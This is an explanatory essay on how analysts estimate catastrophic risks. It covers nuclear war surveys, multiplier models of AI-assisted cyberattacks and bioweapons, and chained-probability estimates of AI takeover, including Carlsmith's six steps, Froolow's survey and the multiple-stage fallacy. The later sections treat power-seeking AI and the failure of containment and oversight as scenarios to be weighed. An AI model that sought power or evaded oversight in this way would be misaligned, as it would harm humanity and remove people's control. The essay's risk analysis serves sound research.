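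*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey, which asked experts about the total risk of nuclear catastrophe from all causes. It defines a nuclear catastrophe as an event in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people. The median expert gave this a 5% chance by 2045, or about 0.24% a year.

| Estimate | Event | Probability per year |
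|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a Cuban crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US-Russia war after a false alarm | 0.9% (median) |
| Rodríguez's collection | US-Russia nuclear exchange | 0.13% or 0.38% |
| Samotsvety, March 2022 | NATO-Russia nuclear warfare | 0.8% |
| Williams and colleagues | At least 10 million deaths | 0.24% |

The figures describe different events, and two of them are hard to reconcile. An inadvertent war between the United States and Russia would very probably kill more than 10 million people, yet the model's median for that one cause is nearly four times the experts' figure for all causes together. The model's 90% range includes the experts' figure, so the experts can disagree with its median without rejecting the model.

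### AI and cyberattacks

For the misuse of AI, the baseline is often something that already happens, and the question is how much AI adds to it. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a general method and its application to cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues designed the method because AI companies' safety rules set thresholds for what a system can do, which is not a measure of how much harm results. For each kind of attack, they calculate

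expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

They first estimate the four factors for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if AI could perform certain tasks from a benchmark, a standard test of ability. Harder tasks represent more capable systems, so the same judgments can be used to estimate damage from AI systems that don't exist yet.

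Because the factors multiply, modest changes in each can produce a large change in the total. Suppose AI increases the number of attackers by a factor of 1.5, attempts by 2, the probability of success by 1.3 and the damage by 1.2. Expected damage then rises by a factor of 4.7. If each of the four multipliers has an error factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the total runs from 1.2 to 19.

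*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios that differ in attacker, target and type of attack. The baseline values come from reports on real attacks and historical cases, and one specialist reviewed each baseline model. A Bayesian network connects the four factors and the stages of the attack.

The team's Monte Carlo simulation samples each expert's answers separately and then pools the results, which preserves the dependence among each expert's answers. If one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none, sampling them separately gives a total multiplier of either 16 or 1, matching the two experts' views. If the simulation instead picked an expert at random for each factor, the most common result would be 4, which neither expert believes, and 16 would occur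 only one time in 16.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage. If AI could reliably solve every benchmark task, the estimated damage would be significantly higher still. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and hope that critics will say which ones they dispute.

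Experts disagreed much more about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage) than about probabilities. This is partly because a 40% chance of success can rise by a factor of at most 2.5, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Estimates also varied more for harder benchmark tasks, so they are least certain for the most capable systems.

A panel of nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the effects of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. For the rest, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one specialist checked their answers for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups judged, the models agreed closely with the specialists about probabilities. However, they often gave much lower estimates for quantities, arrived at a lower total risk and were more certain, especially about advanced AI. The models therefore matched the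 specialists least well on the inputs that the specialists found hardest. Nobody knows which group is more accurate, but if the models behave similarly elsewhere, the results for the other eight scenarios are lower and less uncertain than a human panel's would be.

Cyberattacks happen every year, so new data may help settle this. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't change, the model needs revising. No such check exists for nuclear war. But scenarios that nobody thought of are a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear reactors. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers can specify in advance how a reactor might fail, but not how general-purpose AI might. They also report that AI risk modelling has no agreed state of the art, although the European Union's code of practice requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods.

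### Biological risk: a judged multiplier and a measured one

Biological catastrophes caused by people are too rare for such yearly checks, so forecasters must judge both the baseline and the change. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and was 0.4% if a set of safeguards was also in place.

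Dividing the conditional forecast by the baseline gives a multiplier of 5 without the safeguards and 1.3 with them. What the 5 means depends on what the experts assumed about AI progress in the baseline. If an expert's 0.3% already allowed for a 10% chance that AI would reach that level, the risk without such AI would be 0.17%, and the multiplier relative to that risk would be 9.

A ratio of medians can also misrepresent the individual experts. Suppose three experts answer as follows:

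| Expert | Baseline | With capable AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 |
| Second | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1 |
| Third | 3% | 3% | 1 |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1 |

The medians rise by a factor of 5, although two of the three experts expect AI to make no difference. An analyst who wants a multiplier should calculate one for each expert before averaging, and report how much they vary.

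Hong and colleagues published a measured multiplier in February 2026. In their randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and the others with only the internet. In a post-hoc analysis, which was not their planned main test, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That is an error factor of about 1.7 on the scale used here, so this multiplier is less uncertain than any of the experts' inputs in the worked example. But the interval includes 1, so AI may have made no difference or even made success less likely.

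The 1.4 and the 5 are compatible, because the trial's figure is about one task and a catastrophe would require somebody to succeed at several. If five tasks were all necessary and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.4, the chance of completing all five would rise by a factor of 5.4. Across the interval around the 1.4, that factor would range from 0.2 to over 100. In the trial, 5.2% of the participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks, and these were far too few people to show a difference in either direction.

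Even a precise figure for the whole sequence would cover only one factor in a risk model. It would not show how many people would try, whether they would be novices, or how often a laboratory success would lead to an epidemic. Some forecasters try to connect trial results to overall risk with conditional questions. Murray and colleagues mention work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead, who assume a particular result from such a trial and estimate how much more probable it would make an epidemic started by a lone attacker. The result can then be used in a risk estimate, but forecasters still have to judge how much it changes the risk.

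Measured inputs also go out of date quickly. The models in the trial were more than half a year old when the results appeared, and the trial's estimate does not apply to their successors. Forecasts that depend on a stated level of ability last longer, but forecasters can misjudge when AI will reach that level. Most of the experts in the 2025 study did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, yet tests during the study suggested that existing models already did. If so, the median expert's estimate for the current risk was 1.5% a year without further safeguards, rather than 0.3%.

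The cyber study ties its multipliers to a benchmark, so an analyst can update the estimate whenever a new model is scored. This works only until models can solve every task. After that, a more capable model gets the same score as its predecessor, and the experts have to estimate the multipliers again using a harder benchmark.

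## Chains of conditional steps in estimates of AI takeover

No AI system has taken power from humanity, so analysts usually estimate that risk with a chain of conditional steps. Carlsmith built the best-known chain for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand how gaining or keeping power over people would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". All six steps have to happen by 2070:

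| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
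| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and called it "highly-unstable". The figures date from April 2021, and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The note does not give new figures for the steps, but the table rules out some explanations for the revision. Raising the probability that APS systems will be possible by 2070 to 100% would increase the total only to 7.9%, so faster progress in AI cannot explain the revision by itself. If Carlsmith changed only one step, he must have raised either step 3 or step 5 from 40% to about 78%.

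Open Philanthropy also asked other researchers to review the report and give their own estimates. The median was about 9%, but the reviewers disagreed widely. The risk analysts Martin, Chrisman and Englander later fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers. Under that distribution, about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17% and one in twenty above 27%. A few reviewers left steps blank because they did not accept how Carlsmith had divided the question.

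### One survey, five answers

In a 2022 essay, a health economist who writes as Froolow argued that such chains make the risk look higher than it probably is, because people overlook how uncertain each step is. He wrote it for a contest held by the Future Fund, another charitable funder. The fund put the risk at about 15% if advanced AI is invented, and offered prizes for arguments that would change that estimate.

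Froolow found only one published chain with probabilities, Carlsmith's, and ten reviews that put different numbers into it. He therefore surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. He adapted the steps to the contest by assuming that advanced AI is invented and dropping the 2070 deadline. He also added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI to cause the catastrophe.

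A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The arithmetic mean of the runs was 9.7%. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of the odds converted back to a probability.

The computer drew each step separately, so one run could combine a pessimist's answer about alignment (making AI do what people intend) with an optimist's answer about containment (stopping an AI that seeks power). Murray and colleagues avoided such mixing in their study of cyberattacks. A commenter showed how much mixing can matter with two imaginary people, one who gives 10% at each of six steps and one who gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Shuffling their answers lowers the average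 to 2.6%, because nearly every combination contains several answers of 10%.

When another commenter asked about this, Froolow also multiplied each real respondent's own answers. The same survey then gives five different results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each step (geometric mean of odds), then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
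| Shuffle and multiply the answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Shuffle and multiply the answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The gap between 17.3% and 9.7% comes mostly from shuffling, though missing answers also have some effect. For any two uncertain inputs X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

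where E is the mean and Cov the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. Shuffling sets the covariance to zero, so the mean of all those runs is simply the product of the average answers to the six questions. Froolow confirmed this when a commenter suggested it. Multiplying the averages gave 9.74%, without any simulation.

Froolow accepted that shuffling might roughly halve the result, but thought this tolerable when the estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The difference mattered for the Future Fund, because 17.3% supports its own figure of 15% while 9.7% is well below it. Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why pessimists give high probabilities at every step. An analyst may want to remove that pattern if it only reflects temperament, but it belongs in the estimate if the pessimists have noticed something that makes every step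 more probable, such as rapid progress in AI.

The 1.6% also depends on a few very low answers. Multiplying by an answer of 10% cuts the total to a tenth, and no later answer can raise it again, because none can exceed 100%. When Froolow left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. He called this an important limitation that he had overlooked.

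### Which average is the probability?

Several commenters objected that 1.6% is not the probability of a catastrophe, even if the simulation is right. In Froolow's results, 7.6% of the runs had a risk above 35%. Those runs alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, so the overall probability must be more than 1.6%.

One critic illustrated the point with a game in which a player wins if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second is biased, and is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 98% of the time or one that does so 2% of the time. The chance of winning is therefore either 49% or 1%, and somebody who doesn't know which should use the average, 25%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 9%. Suppose the player gains $80 for a win and pays $20 for a loss. At 25%, the game is worth $5 on average, so the player should accept. At 9%, the player would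 expect to lose $11 and would refuse.

Froolow replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and that both averages were defensible. He mainly argued that any single figure hides the spread. He used the analogy of a house in a district where one electrician did dangerous work. The house has a 50% chance of burning down each year if that electrician wired it, and a 1% chance otherwise. An owner who knows only the average risk might buy expensive insurance, but it would be more sensible to find out who did the wiring and then either sell the house or stop worrying.

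The geometric mean has a good record for pooling forecasts. Another commenter quoted a defender of the method, who cited two large comparisons in which it did better than the arithmetic mean. But the same defender recommends the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions exclude each other. Froolow presents his shuffled runs as different worlds we might be in, and we can be in only one of them, so the critics are right that the probability is 9.7%. The geometric mean might be a reasonable way to pool the 42 respondents' own totals, which would give 2.3%.

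The survey also doesn't show that there is an even chance of living in a low-risk world. Suppose one respondent gives a step 50% because they think it depends on pure luck, and another gives 50% because they think it is either nearly certain or nearly impossible but can't tell which. Only the second respondent believes in two very different kinds of world, but the survey records the same answer for both. The spread in Froolow's results measures how far the respondents disagree. No fact about the world corresponds to which respondent's answer the computer drew.

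Froolow also looked for the step that best distinguished runs with a risk below 3% from runs above 35%. Answers about incentives were nearly the same in both groups. Containment separated them much better, and most runs in which an AI had less than an even chance of overpowering humanity were low-risk. Containment also explained most of the difference between self-described experts and the other respondents. The experts put the chance that humanity would fail to stop a misbehaving AI at three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. The difficulty of alignment mattered too, since hardly any high-risk run had a probability of 20% or less for that step. Froolow's summary recommends containment as the best research question, but his conclusion recommends alignment. Either is a reasonable place to look for the source of the disagreement.

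### Adding dates

In a later essay, Froolow changed the structure of the chain instead of its numbers. Carlsmith's steps share a deadline but have no individual dates, so the model cannot represent somebody solving alignment just in time. Froolow turned the chain into a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe caused by an AI that nobody controls, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war. Whichever comes first prevents the others.

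He kept the probability of each step at the survey's average and drew the dates at random from the respondents' answers, so that only the timing could change the result. The risk of an AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. The median respondent expected a catastrophe in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that uses only the medians, the solution always arrives a few years too late, but a model that draws from all the answers includes the roughly one-fifth of respondents who expected the solution first. In another test, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

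The estimate could only fall, because adding competing outcomes to a model can only lower the chance that a particular one happens first. The size of the reduction depends on strong assumptions. In the model, somebody solves alignment at a single moment and the risk from uncontrolled AI then drops to zero, but real companies might not all use the solution. Respondents may also have allowed for a timely solution when they judged the original steps, in which case the model counts it twice. Not all of the reduction is good news, since part of the probability moved to other disasters. Froolow uses the model to show that one unexamined assumption about structure can change the result by a third, although most of the debate is about the numbers. He does not claim that his model is better than Carlsmith's for every purpose.

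### A model that anyone can change

Martin, Chrisman and Englander published an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain in 2023, using Analytica, a program that displays models as diagrams. Users can set the six probabilities with sliders or select a particular reviewer's answers. They can also add uncertainty to each step and see how the overall probability changes.

The team put progressively wider distributions around Carlsmith's six figures while keeping each median fixed. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, which seems paradoxical because knowing less about AI appears to make it safer. The effect reverses if the model instead assumes that humanity survives only if it solves six problems, in which case more uncertainty raises the median risk.

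Both effects are specific to the median. Multiplying uncertain factors lowers the median of their product. That product is the probability of catastrophe in one version and the probability of survival in the other. The mean fell only slightly, and that fall came from holding the medians of the inputs constant instead of their means.

Froolow took his method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations although our galaxy has so many stars. The spread matters there because the puzzle depends on the probability that the number of other civilisations is zero, which the average number doesn't show. If the galaxy is equally likely to contain 10 billion other civilisations or none, the average is 5 billion, but there is still a 50% chance that we are alone in it. In the AI model, by contrast, each run already produces a probability of catastrophe,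 so the overall probability is the average of the runs.

A chain also leaves out general reasons for trusting or distrusting such arguments. The Analytica model lets users add and weight several of these reasons, including the poor record of past predictions of disaster and the fate of species that met a more intelligent one. Participants at a workshop on the model suggested giving these reasons as much weight as the chain itself.

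The participants also found the later steps hard to judge. Even if step 3 is true and safe systems are much harder to build, some careful companies may have built them anyway, and those systems could help defend against the dangerous ones. Judging step 4 therefore requires imagining worlds with and without such defenders, worlds where smaller accidents have already prompted a response, and worlds where an AI takes over too quickly for anyone to react. The probability for step 4 has to be an average over all of these, weighted by how likely each is given steps 1 to 3.

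### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, argues that people can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The AI researcher Nate Soares made the same criticism of Carlsmith's chain in his review of it.

Small differences between moderate probabilities have large effects in a long chain. Six steps with a probability of 80% each give a total of 26%, and six with 90% each give 53%. Somebody who says 80% at every step when the right answer is 90% seems to make only a small error each time, but their total is about half what it should be.

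One cause of totals that are too low is that people judge each step without fully assuming the earlier ones. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of six steps has a probability of 95% if it is hard and 50% if it is easy. Somebody who judges every step separately gives each one 72.5%, which multiplies to 14.5%. The correct total is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.5⁶, or 37.5%. The correct conditional probability rises from 72.5% at the first step to 93% at the sixth, because each step that happens makes it more likely that AI is hard to control. Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances probably failed for this reason.

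Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower the probability of a later one. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments may respond forcefully, which would make it harder for the systems to take over completely. So the analyst cannot assume that insufficient conditioning makes every chain's estimate too low, and has to ask what each earlier step would reveal or provoke.

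Reluctance to give high probabilities has a more predictable effect, which is to lower the total. If a step with a probability of 90% is divided into two equally likely parts, each should get about 95%. People who think anything above 90% sounds overconfident might say 90% for both. Dividing all six steps this way would lower the total from 53% to 28%, even though the scenario is the same. Critics of Froolow's survey thought some respondents had probably answered this way.

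Chains also leave out other routes to takeover. If there is a 26% chance that all six steps happen, and a 15% chance of a takeover by some other route when they don't, the total is 37%. Participants at the workshop described takeovers in which people gradually hand over power to AI systems by entirely legal means. Such a takeover could bypass step 4 because it wouldn't require a trillion dollars of damage first.

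Some steps in a chain may not be necessary. One commenter on Froolow's essay argued that people would build APS systems out of curiosity even without strong incentives, and that somebody would deploy a dangerous one even if safe ones were easy to build. Removing step 2 raises Carlsmith's original total from 5.1% to 6.4%, and removing step 3 as well raises it to 16%. The 16% is too high, however, because Carlsmith's 65% for step 4 assumes that safe systems are hard to build. If they were easy to build, fewer deployed systems would be dangerous, and step 4 would need a lower probability.

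The argument for using chains is that people also make errors when they judge the total probability directly. Froolow points out that people tend to feel that a series of probable steps with one improbable step must be at least moderately probable overall, when it is less probable than its weakest step. A story whose six steps all seem likely can easily feel 80% likely, but each step would need a probability of more than 96% for that to be true. If each step has a probability of 80%, the total is about 26%, and the direct judgment is three times too high.

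The fallacy also doesn't show how far to correct a particular chain. An analyst who suspects it and raises all six steps from 80% to 90% doubles the estimated risk without learning anything about AI. It is better to estimate the steps and the total separately, then look for the reason if they differ. In Froolow's survey, the respondents' direct estimates roughly matched the products of their steps. That counts against a large bias in this group, unless people adjusted their answers to make them match. In Samotsvety's forecasts of a nuclear strike on London, the chain gave a lower figure than the direct estimate, as we would expect from the fallacy.

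### Counting ways to survive

Instead of listing what must happen for AI to destroy humanity, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, list what could prevent it. The argument that Cappelen and colleagues examine has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. There are four "survival stories", two for each premise:

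- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

A reply in the same journal, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes this as reversing the usual order of thought, since one assumes destruction and then asks what might save us. With T, C, A and O for the four stories, the probability of doom is

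P(not-T) × P(not-C | not-T) × P(not-A | not-T and not-C) × P(not-O | not-T, not-C and not-A).

If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of coming true when the earlier ones have failed, the probability that none comes true is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, that probability is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, and several of the stories are cases in which one of his steps fails. In a technical plateau, for example, step 1 fails. But omitting a route to disaster makes Carlsmith's figure too low, whereas omitting a way to survive makes a figure like the 6.25% too high.

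The choice of what to multiply has a still larger effect when the probabilities express ignorance. Soares thinks that humanity survives only if several things all go right. Somebody who listed four such things and gave each a 50% chance would put survival at 6.25% and doom at 93.75%. If they instead listed four survival stories, any one of which would be enough to save humanity, and gave each a 50% chance, they would put survival at 93.75% and doom at 6.25%. A person who has no idea how probable each item is can therefore get either answer, depending on whether all four items are needed or any one is enough, which is a factual question that assigning 50% to each item doesn't settle.

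Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that 6.25% is too low even for somebody who gives every story a 50% chance. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which only works if that AI is aligned. If half of the possible methods of oversight depend on alignment, oversight has a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, instead of 50%, and the probability of doom becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. A ban on powerful AI is also a crude form of oversight. If a third of the methods depend on alignment, a third on a ban and a third on neither, only the last third remains after both have failed, and the probability of doom is 10.4%.

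This correction is right for somebody who gave oversight 50% without assuming that the other stories had failed. But the formula uses the chance of oversight given that they have failed, and somebody who estimated that has already excluded the methods that depend on those stories. Reducing the 50% again would count the same problem twice. Grossi's example is therefore a good illustration of how people forget to condition, the mistake behind the multiple-stage fallacy, but it doesn't show that the probability of doom is above 6.25%.

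Grossi's objection to the list is harder to answer. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a story to cover any ways of surviving that they have not thought of. If that story has a 50% chance of being true, the probability of doom halves to 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the probability falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for choosing a number for the unknown stories, so any estimate of doom holds only under a stated assumption about them. Carlsmith's chain has a similar problem, because nobody can say how many unknown routes to a takeover it leaves out, and including them would raise his estimate.

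These figures also cover a much longer period than Carlsmith's, which ends in 2070. Cappelen and colleagues explain in their response to critics that they are considering failures of alignment over thousands of years, so an estimate of 6.25% over that period can be compatible with a much lower risk by 2070. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book on AI and extinction, warns against comparing such figures directly because definitions, conditions and time horizons vary.

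Grossi adds that the stories can affect one another in ways the formula does not show. Suppose humanity tries to ban powerful AI and fails, but research funding disappears in the meantime. The methods for overseeing powerful AI would then be out of date when it arrives. He sees a parallel in nuclear energy, where accidents may have slowed the development of safer reactors and left older ones in use.

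Whether attempting a ban raises or lowers the probability of doom then depends on the numbers. If no ban is attempted and each of the other three stories has a 50% chance, the probability of doom is 12.5%. An attempt with a 50% chance of success lowers it to 8.75%, even if failure would cut the chance of oversight from 50% to 30%. But if the attempt has only a 10% chance of success, and failure would cut the chance of oversight to 40%, it raises the probability of doom to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 13.5%.
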